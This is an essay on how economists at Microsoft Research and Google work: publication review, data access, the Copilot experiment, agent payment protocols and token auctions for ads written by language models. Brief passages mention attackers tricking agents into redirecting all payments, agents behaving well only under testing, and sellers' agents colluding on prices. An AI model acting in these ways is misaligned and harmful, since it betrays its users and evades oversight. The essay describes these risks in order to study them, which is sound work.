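| Track record | Journal articles, working papers and a job-market paper | At least one paper submitted, and experience of top conferences |
| Base pay | $100,600 to $199,000 (up to $215,400 in New York) | $136,000 to $200,000, plus bonus and equity |

The comparison is uneven, because one position is for training and the other is a regular job. Microsoft's permanent researchers do more for the company, as Immorlica's account of her work on Bing and Azure shows. In a blog post from about 2017, Microsoft Research wrote that it did not expect junior researchers to "jump right in to address problems of the company", which suggests that it expected more of senior ones. Peter Lee, then head of Microsoft Research, told Xconomy in 2013 that he sorted projects into four quadrants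 and let no researcher work in only one. He thought his staff had put the most resources into the "mission-focused" quadrant without direction from senior management, and warned that too much of such work limits people's imagination.

Many people who work on the group's papers will soon need to impress a university. Microsoft Research (2021) offered pre-doctoral assistants two years of work on research for peer-reviewed journals, with the chance to take classes at places such as Harvard or MIT before starting a PhD. Interns are PhD students who stay for 12 weeks. For the summer of 2026, Microsoft Research listed market design and "the economics of Artificial Intelligence" among the group's research areas, so a doctoral student who wanted to write about AI agents could see that Microsoft was interested.

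### Access to company data

Microsoft gave economists access to its advertising data early on. Chayes said in Xconomy's *"The Best Place in the World" for Interdisciplinary Research* (2008) that Susan Athey, then visiting from Harvard, was working with the company's search-ad data. The 2025 notice also offers postdocs access to data on search and software use.

This access made possible a study of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant built into the company's office programs. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms, half of them chosen at random to receive Copilot. Microsoft's programs recorded how long people spent on email, in meetings and on documents, but not what they wrote. Using Copilot in at least half of the weeks cut workers' time on email by 3.6 hours a week, or 31 percent, but did not significantly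 change their time in meetings.

University economists could hardly have run this experiment without Microsoft. Its marketing team recruited the firms, which could buy at most 300 licences each and agreed to assign at least 50 of them at random. Three of the four authors worked at Microsoft Research. They published the weak result on meetings along with the strong one on email, which suggests they were not writing to promote the product. The data limited what they could study, because the records measure time and, as Dillon and colleagues acknowledge, they lacked clear measures of productivity.

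Garrett Johnson, an academic outside Google, disclosed in a conference document of the FTC, the US consumer-protection and competition agency, that he studied the effectiveness of online ads with Google co-authors between about 2015 and 2017. He said Google gave the proprietary data to those co-authors. Researchers who depend on such data have reason to stay on good terms with the people who control it, even if nobody edits their papers.

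### Review before publication at Google

Google's standard review checks papers for trade secrets, among other things. In 2020 the company added a second check. According to *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020), a Reuters story published in Insurance Journal, Google told researchers on internal web pages to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before taking up certain subjects. These included bias in Google's own services, location data, systems that recommend or personalize web content, and dozens of others. Reuters named only some of them, and auctions were not among those.

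Market Algorithms was part of Google's research division, so the rule presumably applied to its economists when they worked on a listed topic. A proof about reserve prices would probably have needed only the standard review, but a study of whether Google's auctions show job ads to fewer women than men would have counted as research on bias in a Google service.

One of the papers that Google's reviewers changed was "What are you optimizing for? Aligning Recommender Systems with Human Values". A draft warned that recommendation software could promote disinformation, unfair results and political polarization. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they need not hide the real challenges. The published version instead says that these systems can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content. The authors also removed all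 references to Google products.

Legal risk was another reason for changes. A separate paper found that AI systems can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material. The draft explained how this might break copyright or European privacy law, but the authors removed that discussion after company reviews. One Google employee described more than 100 emails between researchers and reviewers.

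The antitrust cases made legal risk more serious for economists who study ads, because a sentence about how an auction setting raises prices could be cited in court. Google's lawyers have probably considered this, though that is an inference from their incentives. Reuters did not report that they had blocked any paper on auctions.

Google declined to comment on the Reuters story. Jeff Dean, who oversaw the research division, said that month that the company was working to improve its reviews because too many checks "can become cumbersome". Margaret Mitchell, a senior scientist at Google, saw a risk of censorship. In February 2021, managers promised staff a simpler process in which most papers would need no extra vetting, according to ARY News' *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt*. Dean conceded that the sensitive-topics review "is and was confusing".

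By 2023 Google's main worry about publishing was competition. At a quarterly meeting of the research division, about three months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Dean said that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers. He said that from then on Google would share papers only after it had turned the work into products. The Washington Post reported this from two anonymous sources, and Slashdot, a technology news site, quoted the report.

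Dean was addressing the whole division, so the new policy probably covered the economists' work on AI. It is less clear whether a theorem about auctions counted as an AI discovery. Much of the older advertising research came from products already in use, so waiting for a product before publishing would have changed little. The policy would have mattered more for a new way to sell ads inside a chatbot's answers, because an early paper could have given competitors the idea.

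Google continued to publish. On February 28, 2023, Yeh wrote on the company's behalf in *Google Research, 2022 & beyond* that sharing knowledge was "essential to Google's research philosophy". Publishing was still part of the job in the later Market Algorithms notice.

Google DeepMind tightened its publication rules, the Financial Times reported in April 2025. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the main points of the report. "Strategic" papers about generative AI are embargoed for six months, and researchers often have to convince several colleagues that a paper should be published at all. Researchers also said that DeepMind had withheld work that showed Google's models performing worse or revealed weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. DeepMind replied that researchers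 now learn early on what they can publish, and that it still releases hundreds of papers a year, according to a summary on the personal blog joshuaberkowitz.us.

The Financial Times spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Their accounts are evidence about DeepMind, including its game theorists, but not about the economists at Google Research, who might still face DeepMind's restrictions when they write with colleagues there. If the reports are right, they matter for research on AI agents in markets, because the obvious experiment is to have agents built on different companies' models bargain with one another, and a laboratory that holds back unflattering comparisons might not publish the results.

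Fortune (2026) described delayed models, departures of well-known staff and a public dispute with employees over defence contracts at DeepMind. The same year, PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* cited a Financial Times report that Google had reassigned most of the scientists behind AlphaFold, its protein-structure program, as part of a new research strategy. Reassigning researchers can steer research as much as a publication rule does, because it changes which papers they write.

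### Microsoft's policy, and the papers nobody writes

Microsoft's written policy is more favourable to publication. Microsoft Research's *Open Access Policy* authorizes researchers to sign standard agreements with publishers and reserves a licence for the lab to post their papers in its open repository. When Microsoft Research announced the policy, it quoted Lee, a manager, on the aim of "promoting open publication of all research results". The policy does not guarantee that researchers may publish every finding about Bing's auctions, and data agreements or lawyers may still impose conditions.

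The documented cases at Google are edits to papers already written. Self-censorship is harder to see. A researcher who has heard about the 100 emails may pick a topic that needs none, which leaves no draft for a journalist to compare with the published version. Economists would expect some of this, since the rule makes some topics harder to publish on without affecting others. The size of the effect is unknown.

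Google does not appear to have suppressed every awkward finding about its auctions. In 2018 its researchers published a simulation of linked auctions in which buyers lost while the seller's revenue rose, though this was before the sensitive-topics review and the antitrust rulings.

### What the field's main conference rewards

Economists at both companies submit papers to the ACM Conference on Economics and Computation (EC), which Google's notice lists first among ten example venues. Its reviewers judge papers on significance, originality, relation to earlier research, technical quality and exposition. According to the EC'26 *Call for Papers*, a submission should also contain everything an expert needs to "fully verify the central claims".

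Proofs are the easiest results for outsiders to verify, because a reader can check every step. Experiments on a live ad system are harder to verify, because outsiders cannot repeat them. The ACM Conference on Economics and Computation (EC) strongly encourages authors to submit their code and data but does not require it, so it can accept studies that use a company's private records.

The conference takes more than theorems. EC'25's *Call for Contributions* divided papers into four tracks:

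- **Theory:** progress on theoretical problems, or techniques that others can use.
- **Applied modeling:** new models of something in the real world.
- **Empirics:** insights from real or synthetic data, including experiments.
- **AI:** methods from artificial intelligence applied to topics in economics and computing.

In 2026 EC's organizers stopped asking authors to choose a track and let an algorithm match each paper to one of thirteen chairs. Both years' lists of topics include the economics of large language models, and EC'26 includes a workshop on game theory and mechanism design with these models. By then, writing a paper about language-model agents was no longer risky for a young theorist.

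An alignment question suits EC when the author can say who the players are, what each of them wants and what counts as a good outcome. In the earlier auction, a language-model agent undervalued the item, which reduced welfare by $3. If the agent makes this mistake with probability *q*, the expected loss is 3*q* dollars, or 30 cents when *q* is one in ten. A theorist can ask which auction rule minimizes the loss when there are many bidders, and may be able to prove an answer for every *q*.

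Experiments can measure how often real models make the mistake, and EC accepts experimental work too, but the answer may change with the next model, while a theorem stays true. An ambitious researcher therefore has some reason to treat *q* as given. Collusion between agents and the problem of getting honest ratings from people whose feedback trains a model also fit the format well, because economists already had models of cartels and of people who misreport.

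Other alignment problems are poorly suited to theoretical work. People may not know what they want from an agent until they see what it does, and an agent may behave well only when it is being tested. A theorist can model either problem, but has to start by assuming something about the unknown itself, which is what people want in the first case and how the agent behaves outside tests in the second.

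A paper can also count as both an EC publication and a journal article. Authors may publish only a one-page abstract in the proceedings, which leaves them free to send the full paper to an economics journal, and EC will forward its reviews to partners such as *Econometrica*. In 2026, EC made its final decisions just over three months after the submission deadline. Journals can take far longer, as with the Yahoo experiment on reserve prices.

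### Disclosing interests

EC follows the conflict-of-interest policy of ACM (2019), which is mostly about who may review whose work. Under the policy, authors should also disclose in the paper, to both reviewers and readers, any employment or funding that might influence it. This is awkward under EC's double-blind review, because a footnote saying that one author works for the company whose auction the paper studies would make that author much easier to identify. Readers of the published version see the affiliation, but they cannot tell from it whether a lawyer or product manager asked for changes.

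Economics journals require authors to disclose more. The American Economic Association's *Disclosure Policy* requires authors in its journals to report whether anyone had the right to review the paper before it circulated, and to count access to data as a form of support. The association's *Disclosure Examples* add that authors must report a company's review even if its only purpose is to protect confidential data. The association publishes these disclosures with the articles, so readers may learn more about a paper's origins when it moves from EC to one of these journals.

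ACM's conference on fairness, accountability and transparency (FAccT) went further in 2023. It required accepted papers to include a statement on whether anyone else at the authors' employer had helped design the study, handle the data, interpret the results, approve the manuscript or decide to submit it. One of FAccT's sample statements describes a company's legal department approving a paper. If EC adopted this rule, outsiders could count how often that happens at Microsoft and Google.

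### Promotion and job security

Postdocs usually take their next job elsewhere, and their papers are the work other employers can see. For permanent staff, the hiring notices are only a rough guide to what earns a promotion. Google's notice lists both publications and product impact, and the company introduced new evaluation metrics in 2023 to turn papers into products faster, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*. According to the blog post from about 2017, Microsoft Research encouraged publication but cared more about quality than quantity. Publishing also preserves the option to leave, as Immorlica's move to a Yale professorship shows.

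A good academic record doesn't protect a lab from closure. In September 2014, during company-wide job cuts, Microsoft closed its Silicon Valley research lab, which was well known for its work in theoretical computer science and distributed systems. The New England and New York labs stayed open, and together had about fifty full-time researchers and postdocs across all fields at the time of the internship notice for 2026.

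The history of AI Frontiers suggests that being useful to a product does not guarantee a lab's place in Microsoft Research, although researchers in so small an organization might conclude that they should try to be. The lab lost its place even though its work on models and agents was close to the centre of Microsoft's business.

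## How cloud and model products drew researchers to language-model agents

Advertising had given market-design researchers live auctions to study and data about them. Language models changed their work. Google needed some of these researchers to help build its models, while Microsoft's software for building agents gave its economists a new kind of market to test. Both companies also support technical standards that let agents trade with one another, but these standards leave many economic questions open.

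### Google's market researchers move into model work

Vahab S. Mirrokni of Google Research led the company's market-algorithms research for years. He now lists computational economics among his previous interests and algorithms for generative AI among his recent ones. He works on data for Gemini and co-leads several "Agentic and RSI efforts" within Gemini and Antigravity, Google's software for programming with AI agents. RSI usually stands for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. His wider team still works on market algorithms.

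Of the eight different papers at the top of his publication list, seven are about building or training models. A standard language model compares every word-piece in a text with every other, so a text twice as long takes roughly four times the computation. *Titans* (2025) adds a separate memory for older material, which lets the model handle more than two million word-pieces. Another paper presents PiKE, a method for choosing how much training data to draw from each of several sources and adjusting the shares as training goes on. This is a bit like dividing an advertising budget among keywords. Skill in optimization carries over to such problems, but the theory of incentives has little to add because no one is bidding or misreporting anything.

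The eighth paper, *Procurement Auctions via Approximate Submodular Optimization* (2025), is about buying services from many sellers whose costs are private. Each service adds less value when the buyer already has many. Mirrokni and his co-authors showed how to turn a fast algorithm for choosing services into a truthful mechanism in which no seller makes a loss and the buyer never pays more in total than the services are worth. They tested the method on public data with thousands of sellers.

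Several colleagues have also worked on Google's models. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2026) lists six contributors to the special versions of the models used for the paper: Mirrokni, David Woodruff, Vincent Cohen-Addad, Lalit Jain, Jieming Mao and Song Zuo. Zuo had worked with Mirrokni on the theory of linked auctions. They could have contributed without changing jobs, so the list doesn't show how many of them left market design.

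The paper by Woodruff and colleagues collects cases in which researchers used language models to prove theorems or refute conjectures. Most used an internal version of Gemini Deep Think, which explores several lines of argument at once. The researchers usually split a problem into smaller claims, asked the model to prove each one and pointed out its mistakes. One case concerns the revelation principle, a basic theorem of mechanism design that a truthful mechanism can achieve whatever any other mechanism can achieve in equilibrium. In another, the model found a fatal flaw in a cryptography preprint. Woodruff and colleagues set out to present successful collaborations, and some of them had helped build the model, so the cases are poor evidence of how often the method works.

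In these papers, language models are something to build or a tool for research, and rarely participants in a market. Work on models therefore competed with market design for the same researchers' time. It also taught them first-hand how a model produces text, which is useful for designing an auction over that text.

### Microsoft's agent software and what a cloud company gains

AutoGen lets programmers assemble their own teams of agents. Microsoft's Magentic-One is a ready-made team in which a lead agent makes a plan and assigns tasks to other agents that browse the web, read files or write code. The agents in such a team normally work for the same user. Economists have something to contribute when agents act for people or firms with different interests, as they do in a market.

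When Gagan Bansal of AI Frontiers presented *Magentic Marketplace*, he said the team was building on its expertise with AutoGen and Magentic-One. Immorlica, Lucier and others from the economics group worked on the project with AI Frontiers. In Bansal's example, a customer wants a restaurant that serves empanadas and has outdoor seating. The customer's agent searches the marketplace, asks the restaurants' agents about menus and seating, and makes a reservation.

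The simulator keeps the catalogue of goods and services, runs the search, passes messages between agents and handles simulated payments. Researchers can change the search rule and run the same market again. They can also calculate consumer welfare, because they know what each simulated purchase is worth to the customer. In Google's ad auctions, researchers had to estimate advertisers' values from their bids. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* lists consumer welfare, efficiency, fairness, manipulation and bias as subjects that companies cannot safely study by experimenting on real customers.

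That description appears in Foundry Labs, the part of Microsoft's Azure cloud service that showcases experimental research. Foundry Labs also features *SocialReasoning-Bench*, another AI Frontiers project, which tests whether agents act in a user's interest when they schedule meetings or negotiate purchases. It scores how much value the agent secured for the user and how carefully the agent acted. The page has a link for trying the benchmark on Microsoft Foundry, the company's platform for building AI applications.

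A cloud company gains from agents partly because it charges for the computing they use. Suppose a chatbot recommends a restaurant with one call to a language model. If an agent instead sends two messages to each of five restaurants' agents, receives two replies from each and then chooses, the process takes 21 calls, with one for each message and one for the final choice. A company that hosts both sides charges for all of them. Free software such as AutoGen makes agents cheaper to build, and their owners then need somewhere to run them.

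The cloud company earns this income whether or not the extra messages help anyone. If five more messages in each direction save a customer 10 cents but cost 15 cents in computing, the company earns more and the customer is 5 cents worse off. An economist working for the customer would study when an agent should stop negotiating. A cloud company has less reason to study this, although customers who see no benefit from agents may stop paying for them.

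Microsoft also has a commercial reason to find out where agents fail. In its simulations, attackers got some models to send all payments to the attackers instead. A business that discovered this weakness only after it began using an agent might well abandon the product. Publishing such results is therefore compatible with Microsoft's interests, even though they make current agents look unreliable.

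The research is only loosely tied to Azure, however. Anyone can download the simulator's code from GitHub, and Microsoft reports benchmark results for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If the tools bring Microsoft business, they probably do so by getting people used to building agents on its cloud. Neither Foundry Labs page gives figures for resulting sales.

### How one agent finds, messages and pays another

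Agents from different companies need a common way to communicate before they can trade. In April 2025, Google announced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a shared set of rules for messages between agents. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) adds a way to show that a user has authorized a purchase. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for standards that replace passwords, describes how AP2 works.

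Suppose a user wants two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale. They are worth $180 to her, and she sets a limit of $150. With both protocols, the purchase would go roughly as follows:

1. The user approves two signed records, called mandates. The checkout mandate states what she wants to buy, and the payment mandate states how she will pay, including the limit and the card. Both are "open" because there is no final order yet.
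2. Each ticket seller's agent has published an agent card, a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it. The user's agent reads these cards and chooses whom to contact.
3. The agents exchange messages about seats and prices, and one seller's agent offers the tickets for $140.
4. The user's agent accepts. The mandates become "closed" and now authorize a payment of $140 for this particular order. If the user were present, she would approve the final order herself.
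5. The seller, the card network and the bank can each check the mandates, and the payment goes through.

A digital signature depends on both the content of a record and a key that only the signer holds. Other people can check the signature without knowing the key, and if someone changes $140 to $240, the check fails. A related standard, Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, links the user's identity to such a key. Under this standard, each party can also be shown only part of the record, so the bank doesn't have to see everything the seller sees. If the user later disputes the payment, the mandates are evidence of what she allowed.

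Google no longer controls either protocol alone. It gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects, on June 23, 2025, according to Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026). The Linux Foundation counted more than 100 supporting companies at the time. IBM merged its own agent protocol into A2A in August 2025. The first stable version of A2A followed in March 2026, with signed agent cards that let an agent verify who published a card. More than 150 organizations supported the standard by April 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). In August the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation also hosts.

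The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that the A2A standard is used in supply chains, finance and mobile phones. Huawei uses A2A to connect its phone assistant, Celia, to agents inside apps. Tencent is adding it to WeChat so that people can send messages and start calls through a phone's assistant. Google, Microsoft and Amazon support A2A agents on their clouds. These reports come from organizations that promote the standard, and the number of supporters doesn't measure how many purchases agents make.

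AP2 is at an earlier stage. Google donated it to the FIDO Alliance in 2026 and released a version that lets agents pay when the user is absent. The alliance is using AP2 as one starting point for a standard still in development. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair its payments working group, according to the alliance, and a separate group on how users delegate authority to agents has chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI.

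Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* says the donation is meant to widen the protocol's use and make it independent of any one platform. PaymentsJournal's *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* adds that the donation helps Google keep a central place in commerce conducted by agents. These can both be true, because a common standard makes Google's hosting more useful by letting agents on its cloud trade with agents on Amazon's or Microsoft's. The standard also makes it easier for customers to move their agents elsewhere.

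The protocols leave most of a market's rules unspecified. A mandate can show that an agent stayed within its limit, but not that it got a good deal. If another seller had offered the same tickets for $110, the user's agent would have overpaid by $30 even though every signature was valid. The agent might have avoided this by waiting for more offers, but in Microsoft's simulations most agents accepted the first offer they received.

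It also matters who can see the limit. If the seller's agent can see that the user will pay $150, it has little reason to offer $140. The higher price reduces consumer welfare from $40 to $30, while total welfare stays the same. Hiding the limit from the seller while showing it to the bank would help the user. A market designer would have to decide whether to require that, and what to do about an agent that reveals the limit in conversation.

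Similarly, the signature on an agent card proves who published the description but not that it is true. Someone also has to decide which cards an agent sees first and whether sellers may pay for a better position, a problem close to the one search-ad auctions solved. A channel that lets a buyer's agent talk to a seller's agent could also let two sellers' agents agree on a price.

### What Copilot changed at work

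Microsoft's economists also studied how AI tools change their users' work. Dillon, who had led EconML, Microsoft's free software for estimating cause and effect, ran the largest Copilot field experiment with Jaffe, Immorlica and Christopher Stanton of Harvard. The experiment, described earlier, covered 7,137 workers at 66 firms and ran from September 2023 to October 2024. The researchers followed workers for up to 24 weeks after each firm handed out its licences.

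About 10 percent of the workers assigned a licence never used Copilot, and the median worker used it in 39 percent of weeks. Dillon and colleagues therefore reported two estimates for each outcome. The first compares everyone assigned a licence with everyone in the control group. The second is the effect on workers who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks because they were assigned a licence.

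| Outcome | Average before | Effect of being assigned a licence | Effect of regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, hours a week | 11.65 | −1.29 | −3.56 |
| Email outside working hours, hours a week | 2.19 | −0.30 | −0.83 |
| Working time in email-free blocks, hours a week | 26.18 | +1.44 | +3.96 |
| Teams meetings, hours a week | 5.22 | +0.08 (not significant) | +0.19 (not significant) |
| Time to finish a shared document, hours | 287.85 | −41.60 | −72.81 |
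| Documents completed a week | 0.76 | +0.03 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |

The larger estimate is essentially the smaller one divided by the gap in regular use between the two groups. For email, 1.29 ÷ 3.56 implies a gap of about 36 percentage points. This calculation assumes that only regular users saved time. If occasional users did too, 3.56 hours is too high. The 1.29-hour estimate doesn't depend on that assumption, so it is the better guide to the average time saved when a similar firm gives a worker a licence.

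Workers used Copilot most often in Teams, where it can summarize a meeting, yet they spent just as long in meetings. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) suggested in a companion report, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot*, that better meetings might lead people to move more work into them, offsetting any time saved. The later paper instead favours the explanation that a worker can change how she reads email by herself but needs colleagues to agree before a meeting gets shorter. The median worker had only one close colleague with Copilot. Workers with more such colleagues did not respond significantly differently, but even in that group only 37 percent of close colleagues had access on average. The experiment could easily have missed an effect that appears when a whole team uses the tool.

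Microsoft sells Copilot, so a large saving would help it attract customers. Microsoft's *AI Data Drop* openly describes such studies as part of a feedback loop for "helping us accelerate product innovation and boost value for customers".

Several features of the design limit the company's influence on the results. Licences were assigned at random within each firm, so keen workers were not more likely to get one. Before the experiment, the two groups did not differ significantly on any of 25 measures. The main comparison also includes people who ignored the tool, so enthusiasts alone cannot produce the result. The researchers used software logs rather than workers' impressions, and adjusted their significance tests for the number of outcomes. In the National Bureau of Economic Research version, Dillon and colleagues disclosed that three of them worked for Microsoft and that the company had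 reviewed the paper for privacy, but said they had full discretion over the results.

Random assignment does not correct for how firms and workers were selected. The firms had wanted to try Copilot early, and each chose which workers to enter. Average use ranged from 6.3 percent of weeks at one firm to 75 percent at another, so results could differ substantially at other firms. Regular users finished shared documents about 25 percent faster, but the logs do not measure the documents' quality. Part of the gain in email-free time follows from the drop in email.

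## Google's auctions over text written by language models

A page of search results has separate slots for ads, so a search engine can sell a slot without changing the unpaid results around it. A chatbot's answer is one continuous text, so if an airline and a resort both want to appear in an answer to a traveller, the chatbot's owner has to decide how much each may influence the wording and what each should pay. From 2023, Google researchers published several auction designs for making these decisions. Some of these researchers, including Mirrokni, Renato Paes Leme and Song Zuo, had earlier worked on auctions linked over time.

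Auction theory normally starts from what each outcome is worth to each bidder. For text, a list of these values would be impossibly long, because a vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10<sup>60</sup> different ads of 20 words. But an advertiser may have a language model that writes the kind of ad it likes. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The model contains no dollar values, but Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, proposed using its probabilities to describe what the advertiser wants.

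### The token auction

In the token auction proposed by Dütting and colleagues, each advertiser submits its language model and a single number as its bid. The auction feeds the text so far to every model and combines their probability distributions for the next token into one, giving more weight to higher bids. It draws a token at random from the combined distribution, calculates what each advertiser owes, and repeats the process until the text is complete. Dütting and colleagues had in mind a space reserved for commercial content, such as part of a web page, a panel in a chatbot or a character's lines in a game. They mainly wanted to write ads that combine several advertisers' messages, such as an ad for both a flight and a resort that could suit both companies.

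Suppose the next token can only be "flight" or "beach". An airline, A, bids $2 and a resort, B, bids $1. The table shows their models' probabilities and two ways of combining them.

| | "flight" | "beach" |
|---|---|---|
| A's model | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B's model | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Linear rule | 0.633 | 0.367 |
| Log-linear rule | 0.655 | 0.345 |

The linear rule averages the probabilities, weighted by the bids, so "flight" gets (2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.3) ÷ 3 = 0.633. The log-linear rule averages their logarithms with the same weights. Converted back from logarithms, the averages are 0.8<sup>2/3</sup> × 0.3<sup>1/3</sup> = 0.577 for "flight" and 0.2<sup>2/3</sup> × 0.7<sup>1/3</sup> = 0.304 for "beach". Scaled up to add to one, they become 0.655 and 0.345.

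Whether a higher bid helps an advertiser depends on which combined distributions the advertiser prefers. Dütting and colleagues assumed very little about these preferences. If an advertiser's own model gives (0.6, 0.4), they took it to prefer (0.7, 0.3) to (0.8, 0.2), because both differ from its model in the same direction and (0.7, 0.3) differs less on every token. They did not rank (0.5, 0.5) against (0.8, 0.2), because (0.8, 0.2) is further from the advertiser's model but puts more weight on its favourite token. They called these preferences "robust".

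They then required a mechanism to meet two conditions. Under payment monotonicity, if the other advertisers' bids stay fixed, whichever of an advertiser's two possible bids costs more must bring it a better distribution. Under consistent aggregation, if one bid gets the advertiser a better distribution than another against some set of rival bids, it must never get a worse one against any other set. Without these conditions, an advertiser might pay less for a better result, or find that raising its bid helps or hurts depending on what its rivals bid.

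Dütting and colleagues proved that any mechanism with both properties can be converted, by relabelling the bids, into one with a monotone combining rule, in which a higher bid never makes the distribution worse for the bidder. The converted mechanism produces the same distributions and payments, so a designer can consider only monotone rules. This result holds for any partial ranking of distributions, not only for robust preferences.

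The linear rule is monotone under robust preferences, but the log-linear rule is not, as an example with three tokens shows. Suppose bidder A's model gives the tokens probabilities (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and bidder B's gives (0.5, 0.1, 0.4). Both bidders want the first token to have probability 0.5, and it does if only one of them bids. If they bid equally, the log-linear rule gives it 0.556. So when A raises its bid from zero to match B's, the first token's probability moves away from the one A wants.

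### A second price for words

The winner of a second-price auction pays the lowest bid that would still have won, so Dütting and colleagues looked for the lowest bid that would still have changed the token. Suppose the auction uses the linear rule and draws a random number between 0 and 1. It writes "flight" if the number is below the combined probability of "flight", and "beach" otherwise. The combined probability of "flight" is 0.3 if A bids nothing and 0.633 if A bids $2.

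| Random number | If A bids nothing | If A bids $2 | What A pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | "flight" | "flight" | Nothing |
| 0.3 to 0.633 | "beach" | "flight" | The lowest bid that would have produced "flight" |
| Above 0.633 | "beach" | "beach" | Nothing |

If the random number is 0.55, A pays $1, because a bid of $1 would have made the combined probability exactly (0.8 + 0.3) ÷ 2 = 0.55. Averaged over all possible numbers, A pays about 22 cents for this token. The same method charges B about 7 cents. In general, an advertiser that bids *b* expects to pay

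the integral, from 0 to *b*, of *Q*(*b*) − *Q*(*x*) d*x*,

where *Q*(*x*) is the combined probability, at a bid of *x*, of the tokens the advertiser wants to see more often. If it is worth $2 to A to have "flight" instead of "beach", then $2 is A's best bid.

This payment rule requires both robust preferences and a monotone combining rule. Under these conditions, there is a suitable way of drawing tokens for each individual advertiser, but Dütting and colleagues gave examples in which no single way works for all advertisers at once. An advertiser never pays for a token that would have appeared without its bid.

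The incentive results also assume that the auctioneer knows each advertiser's true model, so an advertiser can misreport only its bid. Dütting and colleagues thought it implausible that an advertiser could benefit from distorting its model, because the effects on a long text are so hard to predict. For a single token, though, distortion can reduce an advertiser's payment. Suppose A submits a model that gives "flight" a probability of 1 and lowers its bid from $2 to 91 cents. The linear rule still gives (0.633, 0.367), but A's expected payment falls from 22 cents to 12. An advertiser that could run many trial auctions might well discover this. The token auction is therefore not fully truthful, because the proof covers only the bid.

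### How the two rules follow from training

Both combining rules come from the way developers train language models. Training often relies on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

*D*(*p*, *q*) = the sum over all tokens of *p* × ln(*p* ÷ *q*).

It is zero when the two distributions are the same. In basic training, the developer adjusts the model's distribution *q* to bring it close to *p*, the distribution found in the training text. Imagine that each advertiser's model learned from its own collection of texts, and that a developer now trains one new model on all the collections, weighting each by its owner's bid. The new model should minimize

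*b*<sub>A</sub> *D*(*p*<sub>A</sub>, *q*) + *b*<sub>B</sub> *D*(*p*<sub>B</sub>, *q*).

Only the terms containing ln *q* depend on the new model, and they include the advertisers' probabilities as a bid-weighted sum. The minimum occurs when *q* equals the bid-weighted average of those probabilities, which is the linear rule.

The log-linear rule corresponds to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's comparisons of its answers. The developer maximizes a reward minus a penalty, β × *D*(*q*, *p*<sub>0</sub>), for moving away from the original model *p*<sub>0</sub>. The best distribution is proportional to *p*<sub>0</sub> × *e*<sup>reward/β</sup>. If the advertisers start from the same original model but have different rewards, and the developer trains on the bid-weighted average of those rewards, the exponents are averaged with the same weights. With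 bids of $2 and $1, the result is proportional to *p*<sub>A</sub><sup>2/3</sup> × *p*<sub>B</sub><sup>1/3</sup>.

The linear rule also saves computation when writing the next token, because the auction can pick A's model with probability 2/3 or B's with probability 1/3 and run only that one. It still has to run every model to calculate the payments. The log-linear rule fits the later stage of training more closely, but it doesn't guarantee that a higher bid helps the bidder.

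### What the demonstration produced

Dütting and colleagues tried both rules on a custom version of Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, that let them read token probabilities. They gave one model different prompts instead of training separate models. One prompt asked for an ad for a flight to Hawaii on "Alpha Airlines", and the other asked for an ad for a vacation there at "Beta Resort". They then varied the airline's share of the total bids.

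| Airline's share of the bids | Linear rule | Log-linear rule |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | Both brands | Airline only |
| 60% and 55% | Both brands | Airline only |
| 50% and 45% | Both brands | Both brands |
| 40% | Both brands | Resort only |
| 25% | Resort only | Resort only |

The text moved from one advertiser to the other as the bids changed, and the linear rule produced joint ads over a much wider range of bids. With two competing brands, "Gamma Hotel" and "Beta Resort", the linear rule sometimes mixed up the names and advertised a "Gamma Resort" and a "Beta Hotel", neither of which was a bidder. It named the "Beta Hotel" when Gamma's share was 45 percent, but named Gamma Hotel when that share fell to 40 percent.

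These are single samples, so they show that the method can produce readable ads but not how often it does. Some would also have been a problem for a real advertiser, since one offered a week at the resort for $1,000 and another took 20 percent off all flights, although the prompts mentioned no prices or discounts. Dütting and colleagues expected task-specific training to prevent confusion between brands, but neither combining rule includes a check on offers.

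### Selling summaries, sentences and places

Feizi, Hajiaghayi and colleagues at the University of Maryland objected in *Online Advertisements with LLMs* (2023) that the token auction could require a lot of communication, because every advertiser must supply a distribution and a bid for every token. In the design they outlined, the chatbot first writes an ordinary answer, then a version of it for each ad. Each advertiser bids once on its version, and the auction chooses among the versions. Most later designs also sell something larger than a token.

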